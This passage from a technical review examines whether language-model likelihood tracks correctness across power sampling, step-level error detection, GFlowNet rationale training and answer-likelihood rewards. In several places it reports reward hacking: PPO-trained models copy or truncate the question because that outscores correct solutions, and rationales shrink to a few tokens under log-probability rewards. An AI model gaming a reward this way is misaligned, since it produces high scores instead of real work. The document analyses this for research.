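The theorem also implies that power sampling can improve accuracy on a dataset only if the right responses to enough of its questions are likelier than the wrong ones, since the method redistributes probability only among responses to the same question. Its success on MATH500 therefore suggests that these models do give right responses higher likelihood on enough of those questions.

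The benefit of power sampling may not carry over to models that write long reasoning before they answer. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) tested it on two such models from the Qwen3 family. On MATH500, power sampling lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 76.2% for the smaller model and from 70.9% to 69.4% for the larger, while a majority vote over 32 responses reached 92.0% and 84.8%, respectively. But power sampling raised accuracy in three of four comparisons on programming tasks.

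They argue that power sampling goes wrong by sharpening the probabilities of individual derivations, which makes derivations of the same answer compete with each other. Suppose a model has three derivations of the right answer, each with probability 0.2, and one derivation of a wrong answer with probability 0.3. The right answer has a total probability of 0.6. Power sampling with α = 4 raises each derivation's probability to the fourth power, so the three right derivations get a combined weight of 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048 and the wrong one gets 0.3⁴ = 0.0081. It therefore returns the wrong answer about 63% of the time. Their alternative adds up the probability of each answer over many derivations and sharpens only the totals. It reached about 90% with the smaller model.

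### Four levels of comparison

Accuracy under a new sampling method is indirect evidence about whether likelihood tracks correctness. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) measured the relationship directly, using 14 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families. All have about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and half are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or hold conversations.

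The six datasets were MATH500, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general exam questions (MMLU), medical exam questions (MedQA), programming tasks (HumanEval) and instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval). Zenn and Geiping generated responses with eight decoding methods. Four work token by token, one by sampling at low temperature and three by excluding improbable tokens under different rules. Two search for the most likely response, one with beam search and the other by taking the most likely of several samples. The last two are faster versions of power sampling, including the one by Ji and colleagues.

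They then asked whether higher likelihood goes with more right answers at four levels:

| Level | What differs between the responses | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Within a dataset | The question | Likelier responses are usually more often right |
| Within a question | Only the response | No consistent relationship, except on MATH500 |
| Within a decoding method | A setting of the method | Likelihood nearly always changes, but accuracy may go either way |
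| Across decoding methods | The method | Likelier text is not reliably more accurate |

Within individual datasets, the relationship between likelihood and correctness for Qwen3-8B-Base was almost perfectly linear on MATH500 and weaker but positive on four others. On IFEval, its likelier responses met the requirements less often, as was true of base models generally. Models with further training after pretraining mostly showed positive correlations, including small ones on IFEval. Changing the decoding method made little difference, as did replacing the total log-likelihood with the average per token.

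Zenn and Geiping got the near-perfect figure by sorting the responses into ten groups by likelihood and correlating each group's average likelihood with its accuracy. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual responses, so the correlation between groups can be strong even when many high-likelihood answers are wrong. Rank correlations over individual responses showed the same pattern but were less extreme.

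The correlation also tended to be stronger where a model was more accurate. Likelihood is therefore least reliable as a substitute for an answer key on the tasks where a model most needs correcting.

The within-question comparison measured the correlation between likelihood and correctness across 32 responses to each question. The correlations were spread about evenly around zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average. They were somewhat higher for questions that a model usually got right. Weighting each vote by the likelihood of its response often made majority voting less accurate, as one would expect if likelihood is a weak indicator of which response is right.

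The result shows that likelihood is a poor way to choose among plausible responses. It provides little evidence about whether likelihood can rule out very unlikely text, such as a garbled solution, because the 32 responses came from low-temperature sampling, which already removes most improbable ones.

When a method's settings were changed to produce more likely text, accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No method reliably beat low-temperature sampling across the datasets, even with the best setting chosen in hindsight. Power sampling did well on MATH500, the dataset where likelihood was most informative, but was less consistent elsewhere. The success that Karan and Du report on MATH500 may therefore be partly due to the dataset.

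To limit computation, Zenn and Geiping capped responses at 3,072 tokens and turned off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning, so their results don't establish how likelihood behaves in very long solutions.

### Easy questions and hard questions

Likelihood can separate right from wrong answers across a dataset without helping to tell them apart within any single question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine of the ten responses to the easy question are right, and all ten have the same high score. Only one of the ten responses to the hard question is right, and all ten have the same low score.

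The usual measure of how well a score separates two groups is AUROC. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen right response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has ten right and ten wrong responses, which make 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the right response is to the easy question and the wrong one to the hard question, so the right one scores higher.
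- In 1 pair it is the other way round, and the wrong response scores higher.
- In 18 pairs, both responses are to the same question, so they tie.

The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.9, but the score beats chance only when comparing responses to different questions. Within each question the AUROC is 0.5, and choosing the highest-scoring response is no better than choosing at random.

Real models show a milder version of this. Zhou and colleagues tested five reasoning models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They measured certainty, or how strongly a model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. Certainty is related to likelihood but does not depend on which token the model picked. For every model and all four measures of certainty, the average score was better at ranking questions by how often the model got them right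 than at picking out the right responses to a single question. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the score picked out right responses at close to chance. For a small Gemma model, the score did fairly well at both tasks.

Information about a question's difficulty appeared early in the responses, while the little information about correctness appeared mostly near the end. Zhou and colleagues used the early part to decide how many responses to sample for each question and the final part to weight the votes. This generated 82% fewer tokens than sampling a fixed 256 responses per question, while accuracy rose from 78.7% to 79.5%.

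Likelihood can fail to track correctness even when the chains of thought being compared come from different questions. *STEP* (2026) used perplexity, which is based on the average log-likelihood per token, to score one chain of thought per question on four multiple-choice datasets. For the two models tested, the AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.49 to 0.58, close to chance.

Other scores can do better when difficulty is held constant. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), models' verbally stated confidence separated right from wrong attempts with an average AUROC of 0.74, even among questions of equal difficulty. The weak results within questions therefore do not simply mean that the models lack usable information about their own errors.

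Judging steps depends on comparing candidates within the same question. When a program must choose between "13 − 8 = 5" and "13 + 8 = 21", the question and the first line are the same for both, so the question's difficulty cannot help it choose. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about weighted voting and proposes measuring how often the higher-scoring of two responses to the same question is the right one.

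A program that flags every step below a fixed likelihood will tend to flag steps in hard questions, where errors are more common. In tests on a mixed set of questions, it could therefore look like a decent error detector even if it cannot find the faulty step in any particular solution.

### Tests on single steps

The power sampling studies and Zenn and Geiping's work score whole responses. Likelihood might work better on single steps, because an improbable token has more influence on the score of a shorter text. Some evidence supports this. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), invalid reasoning segments had significantly higher average entropy than valid ones. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *TokUR* (2025) gives individual examples where a related measure of uncertainty rose sharply at the error,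 such as when a model wrote "7200 − 9600" instead of "9600 − 7200".

A difference in averages does not mean the score can find the wrong step in a given solution. Hard questions may have both more errors and more uncertainty, so pooling segments from many questions can create or enlarge this difference. The individual cases show that a signal sometimes exists, but not how often it is missing at a wrong step or appears at a correct one.

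Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, ran a more direct test. They took responses that contained an error and measured how often different scores located the first wrong step. The responses came from Llama, Qwen and Mistral models working on mathematics and logic problems, and each figure rests on 300 responses. At the stricter of two cut-offs, the results were:

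| Score | First wrong step located |
|---|---|
| Average token likelihood | 10–20% |
| Least likely token | 15–27% |
| Highest token entropy | 13–25% |
| TokUR, highest token score | 25–29% |
| Sensitivity to targeted small changes | 34–45% |

The last score measures how much a token's probability falls after small changes to the vectors that represent the question and the response inside the model. Wen and colleagues choose the direction of those changes to make the whole response less likely. The score located the first error more often than likelihood did for every model and type of problem, but it missed more than half of the errors at this cut-off.

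One example shows why likelihood does so badly. In a logic puzzle, Alice plays right midfielder and swaps positions with Claire, so Claire becomes right midfielder. The model wrote "left" with a probability of 0.77, while the correct "right" had 0.22. Later it began a harmless sentence with "At", which had a probability of 0.25 because "After" and "Now" were also reasonable openings. Ranking these tokens by likelihood would flag "At" instead of the mistake. Small random changes to the vectors separated the two tokens better. In one trial, the probability of "left" fell by 0.08, while that of "At" barely changed.

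Finding the first error in a finished solution is a different task from choosing among candidates for the same next step. Khalifa and colleagues' experiment with GRACE comes closest to testing the second task, and there, choosing the most likely of the sampled steps helped little at best. Both kinds of test used fairly small models, but neither gives much reason to expect plain likelihood to work better on single steps than on whole responses.

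## Putting worked demonstrations in front of the text to be scored

One way to repair likelihood as a score is to keep the formula and put worked demonstrations before the text being scored. Hu and colleagues wanted to train GPT-J to write its own rationales, using the same model's likelihoods as the reward. They found that it sometimes assigned very high likelihood to wrong rationales, so they put three solved sums, with hand-written reasoning, before every text they scored. The trained model became very accurate, but the demonstrations were only one of several possible reasons.

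### The rationale as a hidden variable

Training data often contains a question X and its right answer Y but no reasoning. Hu and colleagues treat the missing rationale Z as a hidden variable, which the model has to infer from the two texts it can see. The probability of the answer is then a sum over all possible rationales:

p(Y | X) = Σ_Z p(Z | X) · p(Y | X, Z)

The rationales that contribute most to this sum are the ones worth learning. Bayes' rule gives the share of each:

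p(Z | X, Y) = p(XZY) / Σ_Z′ p(XZ′Y)

This distribution is called the posterior. In one example, X is "The cat was hungry" and Y is "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry". The sentence "She ate a mouse" has a high probability because it links the two. A model that writes from left to right conditions only on X, so it may continue in a way that does not lead to Y.

The denominator sums over every possible rationale, which makes it hard to sample from the posterior directly. But the denominator is the same for all rationales, so the numerator, p(XZY), can serve as the reward.

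A rationale with a high reward is one that the model finds plausible and that makes the right answer plausible. Neither property guarantees correct steps, and a rationale whose errors cancel can score well on both. The reward also has a bias against writing steps out. Adding one step changes the log reward by

log p(step | X, Z) + log p(Y | X, Z, step) − log p(Y | X, Z)

The first term is never positive. If the model gives the step "9 + 4 = 13" a probability of 0.2, the step raises the reward only if it makes the right answer more than five times as likely. No step can do that if the model already gives the answer a probability of 0.3, because five times 0.3 is more than 1. Solved examples can weaken this bias by making written-out steps more likely. If they raise the step's probability to 0.8, the step only has to make the answer more than 1.25 times as likely.

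### Sampling in proportion to a reward

Most reinforcement learning methods try to maximise the average reward. Hu and colleagues use a standard one, PPO (proximal policy optimization), for comparison. They train their own model as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), so that it writes each text with a probability proportional to its reward. If three rationales have rewards of 6, 3 and 1, a perfectly trained GFlowNet writes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A model trained only to maximise reward moves towards writing the first one every time, although in practice PPO includes a penalty that limits this.

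Hu and colleagues illustrated the difference by asking GPT-J for a random whole number between 0 and 100. Before fine-tuning, the model produced some numbers much more often than others. PPO trained it to give valid numbers, but the imbalance remained because every valid number earned the same reward, so nothing pushed the model toward the less frequent ones. GFlowNet training made the numbers almost evenly distributed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even distribution, which is zero for a perfect match, fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

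The training works by comparing places where a text could stop. Suppose that a rationale has reached the text a. Stopping there earns a reward of 2, and adding b and then stopping earns 6. The model should therefore stop at a quarter of the time and go on to b three quarters of the time. Writing q for the model's probabilities, this is the case when

R(a) · q(b | a) · q(stop | ab) / [R(ab) · q(stop | a)] = 1

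With the right probabilities, the ratio is 2 · 0.75 · 1 / (6 · 0.25) = 1. If the model stops half the time instead, the ratio is 1/3, and the square of its logarithm is about 1.2. The loss is the sum of these squares over all pairs of stopping points in the text. The sum over all rationales, which is impossible to compute, isn't needed because it would appear in both rewards and cancel.

The condition has to hold for every text, regardless of its source, so the program can train on texts from the current model, from a more random version of it, or from a store called a replay buffer. Researchers can fill the buffer with good rationales before training starts.

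*GFlowRL* (2026), one of several later projects in this line, describes the advantage of GFlowNet training over reward-maximising methods as keeping probability on several high-reward lines of reasoning instead of one. This helps when the reward is slightly wrong about which of several good rationales is best, but much less when the reward is badly wrong. If a useless rationale has a hundred times the reward of a correct one, a perfectly trained GFlowNet samples the useless one a hundred times as often.

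### What three demonstrations can change

For the arithmetic task, the reward is the few-shot likelihood p(XZY | D), where D is three solved sums from the dataset. Only the scorer receives these examples. The model being trained has to learn to write good rationales when prompted with only the question.

Hu and colleagues write that the demonstrations improve calibration "to some extent". They seem to use "calibration" to mean that correct rationales get higher rewards than wrong ones, which is looser than the usual sense. They don't report results both with and without the demonstrations, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

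It is easier to say what kind of improvement to expect. After "Question: 9 + 4 − 8 = ? Answer:", nothing tells GPT-J that a series of small equations should follow, and copying the expression is a safe continuation. Three solved sums show that an answer starts with the first two numbers, an equals sign and a result, and that the sentence "The answer is" comes only after the last result. A copy that goes straight to the answer now breaks the pattern. Some invented log-likelihoods for the rationale alone show the effect:

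| Rationale for 9 + 4 − 8 | No demonstrations | Three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 9 + 4 − 8 | −2 | −8 |
| 9 + 4 = 13, 13 − 8 = 5 | −11 | −3 |
| 9 + 4 = 13, 13 + 8 = 21 | −12 | −4 |

With the demonstrations, the correct rationale scores higher than the copy, because the two differ in format and length. The rationale with the wrong sign has the right format too, so it gains just as much, and the correct rationale is still only e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely. The known answer also helps somewhat, since "The answer is 5" is odd after "= 21", but it doesn't help if two errors cancel and the rationale still reaches 5.

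Demonstrations might also make a model copy signs more carefully, but only if it is already able to copy them. Three worked examples of other sums contain no information about whether 13 − 8 is 5 or 6. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method as a whole "improves inference but not the knowledge in the LM". In the arithmetic experiment, a calculator supplied the result after each equals sign, so gaps in GPT-J's arithmetic mattered less than they would elsewhere.

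For another task, filling in the missing sentence of a short story, none of the pretrained models they tried gave high likelihood to plausible stories. They therefore trained GPT-2 Large on the whole training set of stories and used it as the scorer. Training can add knowledge that a few examples in a prompt cannot, but it needs far more data.

### Accuracy on sums

The training questions were sums and differences of three or four numbers. There were 1,000 questions with answers, and another 50 examples with correct rationales, which Hu and colleagues put in the replay buffer at the start. The calculator could only handle two numbers at a time, so the model had to break longer sums into steps. At test time each model wrote several rationales per question, and the final answer combined their results. The test included sums of five numbers, longer than any in training. The table gives the percentage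 of right answers:

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with 3 demonstrations | 15.8 | 11.0 | 5.4 |
| Prompt with 20 demonstrations | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised training on rationales | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

PPO did worse than prompting the untrained model with twenty examples. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the scorer, which could not distinguish good rationales from bad ones. PPO found texts with high rewards that did not use the calculator. Hu and colleagues argue that the GFlowNet avoided this over-optimisation because it matches the whole distribution of rewards rather than settling on one peak.

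### A copy that outscores the solution

They support this account with examples of what each model wrote, along with the log reward. Two of them are:

| Question | Method | Rationale | Log reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 | PPO | 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 | −2.39 |
| | GFlowNet | 8 + 7 = 15, 15 + 2 = 17, 17 + 7 = 24 | −11.72 |
| 7 − 5 + 8 − 0 − 6 | PPO | 7 − 5 + | −1.22 |
| | GFlowNet | 7 − 5 = 2, 2 + 8 = 10, 10 − 0 = 10, 10 − 6 = 4 | −7.99 |

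In the first example PPO has learned to repeat the question, and in the second it writes only the beginning. Both outputs get much higher rewards than the correct solutions. A third example shows the same pattern, with rewards of −13.17 against −27.75, but it is unclear what the question was. It is 1 − 9 + 8 in the paper and 1 − 9 − 8 in the slides that Hu and colleagues showed at a 2024 conference, which give the same rewards. PPO's output was "1 − 9 − 8", so it either copied the question exactly or got a sign wrong.

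The log-reward gap for 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 is 9.33, which would make the copy about 11,000 times as likely as the solution if the log rewards are plain log-likelihoods. They may not be, because during training Hu and colleagues raised the likelihood to the power 1/T, where the reward temperature T fell from 1.1 to 0.5. At T = 0.5 this squares the likelihood, as power sampling with α = 2 does. They do not state whether the printed values include this step. If they do, the copy is still much more likely than the solution, by a factor of about 100 if T was 0.5, which halves the gap in log-likelihood, and by a factor of nearly 29,000 if T was 1.1.

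Length explains part of this, because the solution has 17 numbers and signs and the copy has 7. But the solution also has a lower average per symbol, about −0.69 against −0.34, so dividing by length would not fix the ranking.

The answer's likelihood probably explains the rest. If the reward includes the answer, as its definition requires, the right answer "24" must have a log-likelihood of at least −2.39 after the copy. Without a temperature, that is a probability of at least 0.09, even though nothing in the copy calculates the sum. Correct reasoning could raise the answer's probability by at most a factor of eleven, which is too little to make up for the many extra tokens.

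Hu and colleagues also do not say whether the three demonstrations came before the text when they computed these values. If they did, the demonstrations failed to make a solution in the right format likelier than a bare copy, which is what they should do best. Otherwise, the values show the original problem and are no evidence about whether demonstrations fix it. PPO's behaviour suggests that the demonstrations were included. The paper describes the few-shot reward as the one used in training, and if PPO used it too, the model learned to copy because copying still scored well with demonstrations in place.

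### What the seed rationales contributed

The same numbers cast doubt on the explanation of the GFlowNet's success. If these were its training rewards, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would write the copy about 11,000 times for every correct solution. The actual one wrote the correct solution, and it got 95.2% of three-number sums right when sampled at a temperature of 0.1. At such a low temperature, samples are mostly the model's most probable rationales, so those must have been mostly correct, which is the opposite of what matching this reward would produce. Something other than matching the reward accurately must have kept the GFlowNet from writing copies.

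The 50 correct rationales in the replay buffer are the obvious candidate. Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer of them:

| Length of the sum | No correct rationales at the start | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 numbers | 22.6 | 58.6 | 48.8 | 95.2 |
| 4 numbers | 5.8 | 52.3 | 56.8 | 75.4 |
| 5 numbers | 3.4 | 20.2 | 24.6 | 40.7 |

Without any rationales, the GFlowNet did worse than PPO at every length. Accuracy on three-number sums fell when the number of rationales rose from 10 to 25, which suggests that results varied a lot between runs.

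Hu and colleagues think that without good examples the model rarely finds a correct rationale, so it has little to learn from. This is plausible, and the problem would remain even with a perfect reward. It also means that proportional sampling and three demonstrations in the scorer were not enough on their own. The comparison with PPO changes both the training objective and access to the stored rationales, because PPO normally learns only from text the model has just written. A fairer test would first train the PPO model on the same 50 rationales.

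The GFlowNet did more than imitate those examples, though. Supervised training on rationales worked well for three numbers but reached only 19.6% for four, while the GFlowNet reached 75.4%. Either the reward or the 1,000 extra questions must have helped. Removing the demonstrations from the scorer while keeping the stored rationales could show how much the few-shot reward contributed, but the paper doesn't test this.

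Starting rationales also mattered in a second experiment, where the model classified sentences about films as objective or subjective. Here the reward used no demonstrations, and GPT-J itself generated the rationales for the buffer. With 20 labelled examples, the GFlowNet's accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 69.1% for supervised training. Without the stored rationales, its accuracy fell to 68.7%.

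The rationales from this experiment also show that a likely rationale may explain little. The most common one for subjective sentences, given in 26% of samples, was that the review is "about a movie review". The model gave the same reason in 7% of samples for objective sentences. That reason fits nearly every item in the dataset and supports neither label.

### Errors in copying

The trained GFlowNet still made mistakes, mainly leaving out a number, copying the wrong number or copying the wrong sign. For 7 + 3 + 4 − 9 + 9 it wrote "7 + 3 = 10, 10 − 9 = 1, 1 + 4 = 5", which leaves out the last 9. For 8 + 5 − 1 − 4 + 5 it wrote "12 + 4 = 16" where it should have subtracted 4. The calculator makes every equation true on its own, so the faulty steps are wrong because they do not follow from the question.

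Hu and colleagues suspect that the scorer rewards rationales with such small slips as highly as correct ones, and suggest using a better or larger scoring model. This is what one would expect, since demonstrations establish the format but cannot show which sign belongs in a particular sum.

Another possible cause is that the model generalised badly. All three of their examples are sums of five numbers, and training included only sums of three and four, so the scorer never rewarded a rationale for a sum of that length. The slips also lead to wrong results, such as 5 where the answer is 14. A scorer that predicts that the answer will repeat the last result should give "The answer is 14" a low likelihood after "1 + 4 = 5". To tell the two causes apart, one would have to score the faulty and correct rationales for the same sums, with demonstrations in front, and compare the rewards.

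### Later uses of the reward

The first test on more realistic problems was a master's thesis. Miller (2024), in *Diversity Seeking Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used GFlowNet training and the same kind of joint likelihood on GSM8K word problems, with a model of 7 billion parameters. There was no calculator. Training used only 16 questions, each with one correct rationale in the replay buffer, and the prompt contained a hand-written example to establish the format. The percentages of right answers at two sampling temperatures were:

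| Passes through the training data | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.8 | 23.1 |
| 10 | 26.9 | 26.6 |
| 23 | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| 30 | 21.0 | 18.1 |

Brief training helped a little at the higher temperature and made no difference at temperature 0. Longer training made the model clearly worse than it was before training.

Miller attributes the later versions' lower accuracy to the instability of reinforcement learning, but over-optimisation is at least as plausible. Miller chose these three versions because they had the best validation loss, so the later ones were apparently still doing well on the training objective while their accuracy was far lower. The thesis does not report how the reward changed during training, which would help to decide between the two explanations. With only 16 training questions, ordinary overfitting could also be responsible.

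Sun, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning*, applied the idea to models that answer questions about images. They trained the scorer on good rationales instead of giving it demonstrations, much as Hu and colleagues trained theirs for the story task. When they let the model explore freely, it drifted into meaningless text. They therefore compared each sampled rationale with a reference written by a stronger model such as GPT-4o, and discarded the sample if its log reward fell too far below the reference's. They tightened this limit during training.

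This filter can remove text that is likely under the model in training but unlikely under the scorer. It cannot remove a useless rationale that the scorer rates above the reference, such as PPO's copies of the sum, because it relies on the scorer's likelihood. The reported failure seems to have involved text that the filter can remove, since Sun and colleagues describe the meaningless text as having high likelihood but low reward.

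Their trained model with 7 billion parameters scored 68.4% on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, compared with 62.7% for the supervised model it started from. Part of this gain came from selecting the final answer differently, by comparing the likelihoods of several sampled rationales and answers. With the same selection method, the supervised model scored 64.4%, so training added about four points. On two other tests, training added 4.4 and 3.3 points. These gains are in final answers, so they don't show whether the steps were correct more often.

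*Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) also uses a GFlowNet to train a model to write rationales and keeps only samples that score well enough against a reference rationale. Both projects rely partly on examples of good reasoning, although the likelihood reward was supposed to be enough by itself.

*GFlowPO* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also used a GFlowNet, but to search for good prompts, so the hidden text was an instruction instead of a rationale. The original reward multiplied the likelihood of the prompt by the likelihood of the right answers to a few training examples given that prompt. To test the second likelihood, Cho and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts and compared it with accuracy on new examples in six classification tasks. In all six, it predicted accuracy less well than a count of how many training examples the model got right. They therefore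 replaced that likelihood with the count and kept the likelihood of the prompt, which restricts the search to natural-sounding text.

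## Rewarding a rationale for making the right answer likely

Given a question X, the log-likelihood of a rationale Z followed by the right answer Y is log p(Z | X) + log p(Y | X, Z). The first term measures how plausible the rationale is as text, and the second measures how well it supports the answer. The joint reward p(XZY | D) includes both terms, so a rationale that only copies a sum can score higher than a worked solution that supports the answer better.

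Several training methods reward a rationale only for how likely it makes the right answer, mainly to avoid needing a program that checks answers. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a program must recognise that "8/5" and "1.6" are the same. This is manageable in mathematics but hard for free-form answers in chemistry or law. The answer-likelihood reward needs only a reference answer. After the model writes a rationale, the training program replaces the model's own answer with the reference answer, and one pass of the model over this text gives the probability of each answer token. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calls such rewards, which automate the scoring but still require someone to supply the answers, reference-dependent.

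### Three formulas

Let the reference answer have T tokens, and let pₜ be the probability of token t given the question, the rationale and the earlier answer tokens. The main rewards are:

- Probability (VeriFree): p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T
- Mean token probability (RLPR): (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T
- Log-probability: log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, which rewards a rationale with the probability that the model then gives the right answer. If only one string counts as correct, this reward equals the average reward a checker would give after the same rationale. When the probability is 0.3, a checker returns 1 for 30% of sampled answers and 0 for the rest, while VeriFree returns 0.3 every time. Removing this randomness makes training less noisy. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, an 8-billion-parameter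 model scored 59.8% before training, 65.9% after training with a separate checking model, and 67.2% after training with VeriFree. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the two training methods gave almost equal scores.

Zhou and colleagues kept only training questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. Longer answers are a problem because a product of many probabilities is close to zero even when each one is high. The table shows what each reward gains if a better rationale raises the probability of every answer token from 0.90 to 0.95:

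| Answer length | Probability | Mean token probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0.59 → 0.77 | 0.90 → 0.95 | −0.5 → −0.3 |
| 50 tokens | 0.005 → 0.08 | 0.90 → 0.95 | −5.3 → −2.6 |
| 500 tokens | 10⁻²³ → 10⁻¹¹ | 0.90 → 0.95 | −53 → −26 |

At 500 tokens, the better rationale makes the answer hundreds of billions of times as likely as the worse one does. But the probability reward is practically zero for both, so the model has nothing to learn from.

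A single unlikely token can also dominate a product. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) compare token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The second product is five times the first, though the two may differ only in the probability the model assigns to one synonym. The means are nearly equal, at 0.54 and 0.55. When they replaced the mean with the product in their own method, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

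Like conditional V-information, RLPR subtracts the score that the reference answer gets with no rationale. It then sets negative results to zero. The amount subtracted is the same for every rationale for a question, so it cancels in algorithms that compare those rationales only with each other. In such algorithms, only the cut-off at zero has an effect, which is to give the same reward to all rationales that are worse than none.

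The log-probability reward treats equal ratios alike. Raising the answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 earns as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1, so a model can learn from questions it almost always gets wrong. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, derive this reward by treating the rationale as a hidden variable, as Hu and colleagues did. Its average is a lower bound on the quantity they want to maximise, the log of the answer's total probability over all rationales:

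log p(Y | X) ≥ average over Z of log p(Y | X, Z)

If half the model's rationales give the answer a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1, the log of the average probability is log 0.5 = −0.69, while the average of the log probabilities is −1.20. The JEPO method narrows this gap by averaging the probabilities over a group of rationales before taking the logarithm.

Using the log-probability as the reward may weaken the link between reasoning and answer. These methods also train the model to write the reference answer after the rationale it sampled. Suppose that the rationale ends with "a total of 7 apples" and the reference answer is 6. With the log-probability reward, the model is still trained at full weight to write 6. VeriFree multiplies that weight by the answer's probability, which is small here. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training at full weight teaches models to give answers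 that contradict their reasoning, but accuracy scores cannot test this hypothesis.

### Short answers and long proofs

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, using four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR have short answers that a program can check, while Alpaca (general instructions) and NuminaProof (mathematical proofs) have long answers that a program cannot check.

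The table gives results for Llama. Perplexity is measured on the reference answer given the model's rationale, so lower is better. For proofs it is the only measure of quality, and a model that assigns high probability to the reference proof does not necessarily write correct proofs.

| Training | MATH, most likely answer (% right) | MATH, sampled answer (% right) | MATH perplexity | Proof perplexity | Rationale length on proofs (tokens) |
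|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 | 3.62 | 474 |
| Reward for right answers | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 | – | – |
| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 | 3.62 | 470 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 3.0 | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 | 3.04 | 9 |
| Supervised, no rationale | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 | 3.04 | 5 |

On MATH, all the rewards lead to similar accuracy when the model gives its most likely answer. On proofs, the probability reward has no effect, as expected, because multiplying the probabilities of many tokens gives a number close to zero. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that only log-probability rewards, whether summed or averaged over tokens, work well in every setting.

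This conclusion depends on which measures count. Mean token probability came very close to log-probability on proofs and was clearly worse only in perplexity on short answers. Log-probability can also do poorly when the model samples its answers instead of choosing the most likely one. With Qwen on DeepScaleR, it then reached 25.8%, compared with 38.6% for the ordinary reward for right answers. Training on log-probabilities heavily penalizes a model for giving the right answer almost no chance, so the model learns to spread its probability over several plausible answers, and sampling then picks wrong ones more often.

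### Rationales that disappear

The last column of the table shows a more serious problem. With the log-probability reward, Llama's rationales for proofs shrank from 474 tokens to 9 (including formatting), and Qwen's shrank from 226 to 5. The models had nearly stopped reasoning before the proof, and their perplexity matched that of supervised training without any rationale. On the short-answer datasets, the rationales also shrank at first but then grew back.

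Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the initial drop to the untrained models. They sampled 1,000 rationales for each of 100 questions. Within a question, longer rationales tended to give the reference answer a lower log-probability. Training with the log-probability reward compares rationales for the same question, so it favoured shorter ones. The probability reward was not correlated with rationale length in this way.

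They tried several remedies. A penalty for short rationales and a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model both preserved the rationales' length, but made the reference answers less likely. They also tried first training a model to predict reference answers after its own rationales, so that it would be used to having a rationale before the answer. Its rationales then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the perplexity still only matched that of supervised training.

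It is unclear why rationales fail to help with long answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that a model has time to do hidden reasoning in its internal layers while it processes a long answer. The scoring method may also contribute. The model predicts each token of the reference proof from all the earlier ones, which already contain the argument that a rationale would have to supply.

The result may also depend on the amount of training. Tang and colleagues report that JEPO eventually gave proofs a higher likelihood than supervised training did. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, that experiment ran about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate.

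### A false step that helps and a sound one that hurts

The answer-likelihood reward can judge whole responses fairly well. Yu and colleagues had people label several responses to each question as correct or incorrect, then measured how well different scores ranked the responses to the same question. On general questions, a rule-based checker had an AUROC of 0.61 and a model trained as a checker had 0.69. Mean token probability did better than both, even when the scorer had half a billion parameters. But a rationale usually states its result near the end, so a scorer can do well by detecting whether that result agrees with the reference answer, without judging the steps.

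The question "Is 91 a prime number?" shows how far the reward can depart from step correctness. The right answer is no, because 91 = 7 × 13. The probabilities below are invented:

| Rationale so far | Are the steps correct? | Probability of "No" |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.60 |
| 91 is divisible by 3. | No | 0.97 |
| 91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. | Yes | 0.35 |
| 91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. But 7 × 13 = 91. | Yes | 0.99 |

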